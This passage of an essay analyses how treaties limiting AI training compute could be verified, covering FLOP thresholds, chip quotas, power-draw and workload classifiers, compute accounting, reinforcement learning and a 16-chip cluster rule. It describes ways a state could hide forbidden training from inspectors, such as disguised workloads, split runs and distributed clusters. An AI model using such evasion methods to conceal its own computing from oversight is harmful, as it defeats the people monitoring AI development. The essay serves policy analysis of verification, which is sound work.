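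*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest limit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, to stop anyone from building an AI much smarter than people until somebody knows how to do it safely. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would set the ban a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and require a licence above 10^25.

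*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. It says that crossing this ceiling would "trigger higher scrutiny", which could mean something weaker than a ban, but Koopmanschap and Barten list the ceiling as a strict prohibition.

To see what these numbers mean in hardware, take an H100 that can perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that it achieves 40% of that speed. In a day of 86,400 seconds it performs

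10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, which could mean 1,000 chips running for 29 days or 29,000 chips running for one day.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval or licence required above | Chip-days needed to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 29,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | 290,000 |
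| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 29 million |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 29 million |

The lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP, would forbid training that many companies have already done. Scher and colleagues cite 2025 estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of 2025. A limit of 10^25 would have allowed both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and a limit of 10^27 would have allowed training runs 200 times as large as gpt-oss-120B's.

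These comparisons go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. The largest runs of 2026 have probably used far more compute than either of those models did.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. They also wanted a margin for better training methods, which produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

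### Dividing the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten sort dozens of measures from the eight proposals into categories, none of which is a national chip quota. The closest is a cap on chip production, which two of the proposals include.

Scher and colleagues would let a council, initially made up of the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips made each year, with room to replace old chips and for modest growth. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have governments assign production quotas to their own countries' chipmakers under an international agreement. They compare this to OPEC's oil quotas and to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's limits on the production of controlled drugs, which are based on estimated legitimate need. They also suggest ceilings on how many chips each buyer may purchase.

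Neither proposal contains a figure for any country. A production quota would also limit the number of chips a country makes rather than the number it has. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but limiting its production would not determine how many ended up in America or China.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines a cap on the hardware that a single developer or researcher may use. Such a cap is closer to a quota, but it does not divide the world's chips among countries either.

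Any such division would be hard to negotiate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, about 1.12 million of them attributed to China. If governments froze the total and each country kept what it had, China would have 1.12 million. If they divided the chips by population, China would get about 17%, or 3.5 million. If all 193 members of the United Nations received the same number, China would get 105,000.

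China would have good reason to reject the first and third of these, and the United States would probably reject the second. Freezing current holdings would also preserve a gap that American export controls were meant to create.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) expects similar complaints about his own proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics could say it unfairly allows some states a potentially dangerous capability while denying it to others. He thinks large chip importers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent limits on their access. He argues that the agreement could still work without the importers' active help, because the companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

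The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite, set national ceilings on warship tonnage and led its members to scrap dozens of large ships. But only five powers had to agree, and the ceilings applied only to weapons. A chip quota would also limit how much AI a country's hospitals, banks and software companies could use, so far more people would have a stake in the number.

A ban on large training runs avoids bargaining over each country's allocation because the same compute threshold applies to everyone. The parties would still have to agree on the threshold, and published proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. In Schelling's terms, "none" stands out as a place to stop, whereas the main reason to choose 10^24 over 3 × 10^24 is that it is a round number.

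The same limit would also affect countries differently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Countries that already had models above the limit could keep running them, while others could not train their own. Under their draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, wherever it took place. Other governments might object to that as strongly as they would to a small quota.

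### How far a quota goes

A quota on its own does not prevent a large training run. Suppose each country may have one million H100s and inspectors can count them to within 5%, so a country could have 50,000 more without anyone noticing. The table shows how long each group of chips would take to reach the three proposed limits. The last column gives the largest quota under which the run would take at least a year.

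| Size of training run | One million permitted chips | 50,000 uncounted chips | Quota that would make it take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 42 minutes | 14 hours | 79 chips |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 hours | 6 days | 790 chips |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 days | 19 months | 79,000 chips |

So a country could reach the highest proposed limit in a month with its lawful million chips. To make a run of 10^24 FLOP take a year, the quota would have to be 79 chips, which is far too few for a country that also wants to run AI models for its population.

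The shortest times are unrealistic, because a model learns in a long series of steps that cannot all happen at once. The calculation also assumes that chips in different data centres can work together efficiently. But even a tenth of a country's quota, 100,000 chips, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

The runs would be even faster under other assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day, two and a half times the figure used here. They assume that the chips achieve 50% of their top speed and use a less precise number format, which doubles the operations an H100 can perform per second. At that rate, the 50,000 uncounted chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and 10^27 in under eight months.

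An error of 5% is not especially pessimistic. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total. Inspectors with legal access to sales records and buildings could do better than researchers using public sources, but those researchers were not up against a government trying to hide its chips.

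How much the error matters depends on the rule. Under a quota alone, a country with 50,000 extra chips can do 5% more computing than it is allowed. This resembles Ford's example of Russia exceeding its warhead limit by 16, an advantage that other countries could probably tolerate.

As with hidden missiles, the same 50,000 undeclared chips become much more dangerous if the treaty also bans large training runs. Inspectors may confirm that none of the million declared chips is being used for a forbidden run, but they are not monitoring the undeclared chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP within a week.

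A quota can still support a training ban by slowing down any country that breaks the ban openly. A country with 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP after it expelled the inspectors, and a country with a million would need one month. Scher and colleagues want the power to cap chip production to prevent a party from building up enough chips for a rapid breakout.

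### What inspectors would have to learn

To verify a quota, inspectors have to know how many chips of each type a country has and convert the total to H100-equivalents, but they don't need to know what any of the chips are doing.

Countries might account for AI chips much as New START accounted for weapons. Scher and colleagues' draft requires each party to provide a register of nearly all its AI chips, listing their types, locations and, where available, serial numbers. The parties would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, so that owners couldn't report working chips as scrap. New START's database covered at most a few thousand large weapons, whereas this register would have to cover millions of chips, each small enough for a person to carry.

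A training ban requires this information too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification of a ban into three steps. Inspectors locate the chips, rule out the facilities that could not support a large training run, and then check that the rest are not conducting one.

For the last step, Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a log of what its chips have done, and inspectors check the log, for instance by repeating some of the work. The data centre must then show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

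A million chips provide 365 million chip-days a year, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 29,000 of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99% of the chips' time. The share falls to about 99.9% for a limit of 10^25 FLOP and about 92% for 10^27. Across the world's 20.2 million chips, it would be 99.6% even for the 10^27 limit.

The highest proposed limit is therefore the easiest to verify, but it also permits the most powerful models. Scher and colleagues' lower limit requires verification to be about a thousand times as accurate. They try to reduce this problem by limiting how many chips can operate outside monitored buildings, and would have inspectors shut down any chips whose use nobody could verify.

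The ban is also more intrusive. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, Scher and colleagues would require the developer to give inspectors access to all its training code and data, which include some of an AI company's most valuable secrets. Inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. At Votkinsk, American inspectors verified a ban for 13 years without entering the factory.

Aguirre is more optimistic. He argues that chips could report how much computing they had done without revealing the data or the model, and that verification would need only a handful of large companies to cooperate. He thinks the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of lawful training among the mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. Scher and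 Thiergart likewise expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of development, though they think physical inspections could often take their place. For now, a credible ban would probably require foreign inspectors in data centres.

Even an inspector in the right building would not have the advantage that Glitman saw in banning missiles. Suppose she finds 10,000 chips training a model. At the rate used above, the run will pass 10^24 FLOP on its third day and 10^25 after 29 days. The chips look the same before and after the run crosses the legal limit, just as the 101st missile looks like the first hundred. She needs to know the run's total compute to tell whether it is legal, so a FLOP threshold creates the same counting problem as a ceiling on missiles.

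| What the rule requires | National quota | Training ban |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how many chips a country has | Yes | Yes |
| Knowing what the chips are doing | No | Yes |
| Adding up the operations in each run | No | Yes |
| Deciding which runs belong to the same model | No | Yes |
| Numbers to negotiate | One for each country | One for everybody |

Exceptions would add to the inspectors' work. Scher and colleagues would allow special permission for runs above 10^24 FLOP in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Inspectors who found a run above that size could not treat it as a breach until they had checked whether it had permission and stayed within its terms.

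### What counts as one training run

The parties would also have to agree on what to count. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. This covers pre-training, in which a model first learns from a very large body of data, and post-training, which includes any later training to improve or specialise it. They set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Without this limit, anyone could download one of the powerful models already available and train it much further.

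A developer might try to get around these limits by splitting the work, for example by giving an old model ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every round is below the limit, but together they come to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the limit. The draft definitions do not specify whether successive rounds count toward a single total. Inspectors would probably notice these ten rounds, because each is large enough to need their approval, but a developer could instead run a hundred rounds of just under 10^22 FLOP and report none of them.

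The obvious remedy is to count all the computation used to train a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a design in which secure processors attach a digital receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation produced it. An inspector could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add them up, even if the developer had split the work into many pieces. This hardware does not exist yet, and they expect it to take several years of research.

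It is harder to decide whether the limit should count the computation used to make synthetic data, meaning training material that another AI has produced. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter to write one token (a short piece of text), and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a developer uses an existing model with a trillion parameters to write a trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and then trains a new model with 50 billion parameters on that text, which takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The new model is well under the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP if only the training counts, but if writing the text counts too, the total is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer has broken the treaty.

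Under Scher and colleagues' definition, writing the text would seem not to count, because it does not change any model's parameters. But the definition includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. The attempts can use much of the compute, and it is unclear whether they would still count if a developer saved them, called them a dataset and trained on them later.

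Aguirre wants an official standards body to write detailed rules for such cases, and has drafted some himself, including rules on synthetic data and discarded trial runs. Clear rules would reduce disputes, but inspectors would then need to know where a model's training data came from and how the developer trained it.

Even the word "operation" needs a definition, because chips perform more operations a second when they work with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues would count both the actual operations and the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, and use whichever was higher. A developer could not then get under the limit by switching formats.

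Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton test ban as a precedent for a numerical limit, but it also shows how measurement error can cause disputes near a limit. Reagan's mistaken charge against the Soviet Union depended on one correction factor, and a FLOP estimate can depend just as heavily on what fraction of their top speed the chips achieve. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, training a model on 10,000 H100s for two and a half days would be legal if the chips ran at 40% of top speed (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP) but illegal at 50% (1.1 × 10^24). The test ban excused slight breaches and provided for inspections well below its limit, and Scher and colleagues' draft likewise starts monitoring at a hundredth of its limit. With those precautions, errors of this size should be tolerable because they affect only runs close to the limit, whereas a run of 10^26 FLOP would be illegal on either assumption.

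A bigger difference from the test ban is that a fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time. An explosion of 150 kilotons does as much damage now as it did in 1974. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. To keep forbidding the same models, the parties would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft now requires any reporting.

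Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the limit regularly, using tests of what new models can do. Each revision would reopen the negotiation over X. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, so that the limit would not have to fall so fast. They may be right that this research needs its own restrictions, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* finds that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically. But to enforce a research ban, inspectors would have to find out what scientists were working on, which is harder to observe than chips or training runs.

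## Where the argument breaks: chips with lawful uses

A ban on large training runs would leave AI chips themselves lawful, so an inspector who saw an H100 would learn almost nothing about compliance. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, an inspector who saw a single SS-20 missile after the destruction deadline had found a violation.

A ban is easiest to verify when no lawful examples of the banned item remain. But a training ban would leave nearly all of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in lawful use. Even Scher and colleagues, who propose the lowest limit, would let companies keep running existing models. Their inspectors would first have to determine whether each group of chips was doing inference or training.

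The verifier must also be able to recognise the banned item. Scher and Thiergart point out that large training runs and other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic, which makes them hard to tell apart at the chip level. Even if an inspector were certain that she was looking at training, that would not prove a breach, since smaller training runs would stay lawful.

A ban is easier to verify if the factories, crews and other support for the banned item have no lawful reason to continue. A ban on large training runs would not close chip factories or data centres, and engineers would keep the skills that a forbidden run requires. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The INF Treaty had this problem at one missile plant, Votkinsk, but a training ban would have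 it at every large data centre.

If a country with a million H100s secretly completed one forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, an inspector who checked one random chip on one random day would have about a 1 in 12,600 chance of finding it, even if the inspector could read the chip's work perfectly.

The closest equivalent to a banned missile would be the finished model, but that is a file. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early plan for monitoring AI chips, warns that a model's owner could copy the file without anyone noticing. Models trained before the ban would also stay lawful, so inspectors who found a powerful one would still have to learn when and how its developer had trained it.

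### Counting chips and measuring their power

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the verifier's job into checking four claims: that a data centre did the work it declared, that this work complied with the rule, that the data centre did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large data centre the verifier doesn't know about. A cheater needs to defeat only the weakest check, so strong evidence for three of the claims is worth little if there is none for the other. Inspectors can test the first three claims, but not the last, by visiting declared data centres.

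Inspectors would begin by counting chips. They could compare each serial number with the register and install cameras to make sure that no chips left the building. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments granted access. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 paper on enforcing American export controls, rates video inspections and remote walkthroughs directed by an auditor as relatively established methods. Counting is the most mature of the proposed checks, but it can only verify a quota.

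Inspectors could try to infer what the chips are doing from how much electricity they use. The verifier can own the meter, whereas a chip's own readings pass through software that the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work such a meter could miss. In the worst case, it could miss slightly more than the chips' full capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic. This is a cautious upper bound, but they also found that an operator could hide at least 41% of capacity.

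The meter misses so much because operations use different amounts of energy, depending on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. The operator chooses all three, and the meter does not measure them. The same power reading could therefore come from many low-energy operations or fewer high-energy ones.

If the verifier could also rerun the declared work and observe some of the chip's settings, the upper bound fell to about 6% of capacity in the best case. For a million H100s, 6% would still be nearly 2 × 10^27 operations a year, almost twice the highest proposed limit on a training run. An operator would have to spread hidden work over the whole fleet to use all of that capacity, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only a tiny part of it.

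Inspectors could also monitor network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched this traffic. The proposal would test whether the declaration is complete, but it does not address whether the declared work is lawful.

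### Telling training from inference

A classifier tries to recognise what kind of work a chip is doing from its pattern of activity. In training, the chip runs data through the model, calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, and updates them. Inference requires only the first step.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise during the update, when the chip waits for its memory and briefly draws less power.

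Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used readings from the chips themselves, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. The result assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings, and preventing a hostile operator from doing so would require protective hardware.

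A classifier with 98% accuracy can still raise more false alarms than correct ones when few chips are training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged about 99% of training but also about 3% of other work. If 10,000 of a country's million chips were training, it would flag about 9,900 of them and about 30,000 others. Inspectors could dismiss many of the false alarms, because a large run keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy for days or weeks, but they would need more information than the classifier provides.

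Both teams also tested whether operators could disguise training as other work. Detection stayed high against most disguises, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected the hardest one only 43% of the time when its training data had not included that disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's detected theirs 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a second test raised that to at least 98%. Their disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator who escaped detection would still have needed more time or more chips.

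Scher and Thiergart suggested another approach in 2024. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, and record their power use. Later they would monitor only the power use and investigate if it differed from the recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

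The recording serves the same purpose as a baseline declaration, and an error in it can make all later monitoring unreliable. Kimpson found that if the operator ran some training while the verifier was making the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign that it had failed.

These are laboratory results. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used no more than eight at a time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, also from 2026, considers whole data centres but tests its method on modelled rather than measured power use.

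Even a classifier that detected training perfectly could not verify a FLOP limit by itself, because inspectors would still have to assign the training to particular runs and add up the operations. The classifier would be more useful at a data centre that had declared it did no training, where a single reliable detection would be enough to contradict the declaration.

### Keeping records and rerunning the work

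Shavit's plan is designed so that a single chip can expose a forbidden run. At random times, each chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and store a short fingerprint of the copy. The times have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a permitted model before each copy was made.

The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each one. If that run had already passed the limit, the transcript would prove the breach. Inspectors would try to detect invented transcripts by repeating parts of the training. Shavit compares a refusal to cooperate with one in a financial audit, where refusing is itself a sign of guilt.

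His formula gives how many chips inspectors would have to examine. If the world's 20.2 million chips were all H100s running at top speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 11,600 chip-days. This is a cautious assumption because a developer needs fewer chips if they are faster. To finish the run in 30 days, a developer would need 386 chips, or one in every 52,000. Inspectors would have to examine about 127,000 chips a month to have a 90% chance of finding one with an incriminating fingerprint.

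That comes to about 1.5 million inspections a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 a year, so this would take about 1,500 inspectors. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would take about 150. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The calculation covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a fingerprint from before a run crosses the limit can't be used to prove a violation.

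The plan remains a proposal. It needs chips whose software the owner cannot alter without leaving traces. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something unrelated, such as simulating the climate. He expected that the owners of some chips would need an exemption from keeping these records until somebody found one.

Rerunning the work is hard because even a faithful rerun may not give exactly the same answer. *Hawkeye*, a 2026 paper, explains that different chips can round numbers differently, as can the same chip when it does the steps in another order. Over a long training run, these tiny differences can accumulate until the rerun produces a different model.

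Verification of inference has progressed further. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can reproduce the output of Nvidia chips exactly, without slowing them down, if the operator records details such as the type of chip and the exact model. The method excludes programs that use operations called floating-point atomics.

A verifier would need to rerun only a small sample of the declared work. If an operator had lied about 1% of its work, 300 random reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one lie. Catching a run of 10^24 FLOP declared as other work on a million H100s would take about 38,000 reruns, which might be manageable if each covered only a few seconds of work. But a successful rerun only confirms the declaration and cannot show that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier also needs the power and network measurements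 to look for undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues combine these checks with whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group.

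Their methods are also meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. At the rate used earlier, 5,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore require inspectors to detect runs about a sixteenth of that size.

### Reinforcement learning

All the classifiers assume that training and inference are different kinds of work, but reinforcement learning combines them. The model generates attempts at tasks, which is inference, and is then adjusted based on those attempts, which is training. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 account of practical experience with reinforcement learning, reports that generating the attempts takes up most of the running time.

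Developers often produce the attempts with the same software they use to serve customers, as Gholipour et al. (2026) note in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a real system in which a small group of machines updates the model, while a larger group produces the attempts and sends them back.

Suppose such a run uses 10,000 chips, of which 2,000 make the updates and 8,000 produce attempts. The updates, which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognises best, would occur only on the 2,000. An inspector who measured the other 8,000 would probably conclude, correctly, that they were running inference. If the treaty counts that inference towards the limit, she would have to show that its output went into training rather than to customers.

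Gholipour et al. explain that the developer controls when reinforcement learning tasks arrive, whereas customers send requests whenever they like. The model also changes after each round of updates, so the machines producing attempts keep receiving new versions. Inspectors might therefore identify reinforcement learning from the traffic between these machines and the ones updating the model, but they would need access to the network or the operator's records. A company that often updated its public model could also produce some of the same traffic for ordinary commercial reasons.

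Inference can also make a model more capable without further training, for instance when a reasoning model works longer on a problem. Daley therefore regards training compute as a useful warning sign for now, but not a permanent measure of what an AI system can do.

### Inspection and secrecy

To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. Daley points out that the answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. Scher and Thiergart think AI code could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons in some situations where governments would want such a treaty.

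Missile inspectors could often avoid this problem, for instance by measuring a missile's stages at Votkinsk or counting covered warheads under New START. Nobody has yet built a comparable way to check a training run while keeping its details hidden that would withstand a determined government's attempts to defeat it.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a theory of why such problems are worse for some dual-use technologies than for others. It depends on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how closely the technology is tied to legitimate industry and other military work (integration). A verifier needs closer access when uses are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is highly integrated. Agreements are therefore hardest to reach when both conditions hold.

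Daley reports their comparison of missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable commercial processes. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system, which Daley blames partly on ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrecy and export controls.

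He places AI computing between the two. It resembles missiles in that a cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation that needs a lot of power and cooling. But a training ban depends on what happens inside the chips, and in that respect chips are much more like fermenters. Under the theory, counting chips is therefore preferable to judging their use, although a count cannot show whether anyone has completed a forbidden run.

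Engineers have proposed several ways to verify the work without revealing it. Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, keeps data encrypted except while an approved program is using it. With this feature, an inspector's test could examine a model and release only a pass or a fail. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. Another option is to rerun declared work in a data centre that both governments have secured, and release only the verdict.

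Confidential computing faces an easier test in a pilot between cooperating organisations than in an arms-control treaty. Companies already sell it to protect their cloud customers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between those products and ones that could resist a government with physical possession of the chip. Inspectors could instead read the code running on the chips, which would need little new technology but would reveal the most information.

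The external power probe is appealing as a compromise because it never reads the code, but a probe that can recognise training might also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover a neural network's design and even its parameters. Even a simple series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments, according to Daley.

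Daley fears this could become a cycle. A government that worries about spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the treaty then use the uncertainty to demand more access, and the worry about spying grows. Daley wants designers to specify what each measurement reveals beyond compliance, and to let the inspected party check what the verifier has collected and kept. He cites recent work that reduced this extra disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work for a whole treaty.

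### How chemical and nuclear inspectors handle lawful uses

Governments have banned weapons whose ingredients remain in ordinary use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does this by defining weapons according to their purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose.

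Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and can also be turned into mustard gas in a single step, so finding a drum of it doesn't show that someone is making weapons. A plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne a year has to declare it, and above ten tonnes international inspectors can make routine visits to check the declaration. For the most dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists, including nerve agents, each country may keep up to one tonne in total for research, medicine and protection. The ban on chemical weapons therefore includes both an accounting system and a small numerical ceiling.

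Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) counts the modern chemical weapons ban among the most successful arms-control agreements, though some governments have broken it. So a ban can be worth having even when seeing the banned ingredient does not prove a violation.

Nuclear safeguards depend even more heavily on accounting. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons may not make any, but they may use uranium and plutonium for peaceful purposes. IAEA inspectors take a plant's opening stock of material, add what arrived and subtract what left, then compare the result with the stock they measure at the end. They judge any shortfall against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They aim to detect a loss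 of that size within about a month if the material is fresh and a country could use it directly in a bomb.

A training ban could use the same method, with the limit on a training run as its significant quantity. The table compares a million H100s with an imaginary plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year.

| What inspectors account for | Significant quantity | Handled in a year | What a 1% error could hide |
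|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium at one large plant | 8 kg | 8,000 kg | 10 bombs' worth |
| A million H100s, limit of 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 chip-days | 365 million chip-days | 126 runs |
| A million H100s, limit of 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 chip-days | 365 million chip-days | 13 runs |
| A million H100s, limit of 10^27 FLOP | 29 million chip-days | 365 million chip-days | An eighth of a run |

At 10^25 FLOP, accounting for the chips would have to be about as accurate as accounting for the plutonium, and at 10^24 more than ten times as accurate. A 1% error is also much smaller than the 6% that Kimpson and colleagues reached under their most favourable assumptions.

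Past computing is also harder to check than plutonium. If the figures at a plutonium plant do not add up, inspectors can weigh the material again or search the pipes. Once a chip-day has passed, only records and the finished model remain. Uranium also has lawful and forbidden forms. Shavit notes that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how a country arranges them and how long it runs them. Inspectors can tell which was made by measuring the enrichment of a sample, but a model's file does not record how many operations went into training it.

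Both regimes combine a prohibition with continuing inspections of lawful industry. The INF inspectors could stop after 13 years, partly because there were no lawful missiles of the banned kind left to count. The IAEA has accounted for civilian nuclear material for more than half a century, and it will have to continue as long as countries use that material. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs would have to keep checking data centres as long as companies used AI chips for anything else.

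## Bans on chip clusters that inspectors could recognise

A treaty could also ban an arrangement of chips that inspectors can see. Scher and colleagues combine such a ban with their limit on training. Under their draft, nobody may keep AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside a declared building that inspectors monitor. An inspector who finds 24 H100s in an undeclared warehouse has found a violation, whether the chips are training a model, forecasting the weather or switched off.

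### The 16-chip rule

The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them can exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would break the rule if they were in the same undeclared building.

A forbidden training run on only sixteen chips would be very slow. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the rate used earlier, or two years at the faster rate Scher and colleagues assume. But their separate limit on further training of existing models is only 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen undeclared chips would reach in six months at the slower rate or about ten weeks at the faster one.

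Outside the monitored buildings, every large cluster is illegal, so the rule restores the first of the four conditions for an easily verified ban. It works like the requirement that a museum missile stay in one declared building. The rule also comes close to meeting the second condition, since an inspector only has to identify AI chips and count to 17. Scher and colleagues think she could identify today's AI chips by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, though they concede that no sharp line separates AI chips from others. The rule doesn't meet the third condition, because companies could still lawfully build data centres, sell servers and employ people who know how to train models.

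A cheater might put 16 chips in each of 100 buildings and connect them over the internet. If the 1,600 chips worked as efficiently as a single cluster, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. The draft would count them as one cluster because they work together, but an inspector in any one building would see a lawful group of 16. To prove the violation, the inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing, and the rule was meant to make that unnecessary.

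The limit of 25 gigabits a second might not catch such a network either. Scher and Thiergart estimate that known methods of reducing communication could let groups of 128 H100s train a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, over links of about 0.1 gigabits a second. The estimate is rough and combines results from much smaller experiments. Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid further research into these methods.

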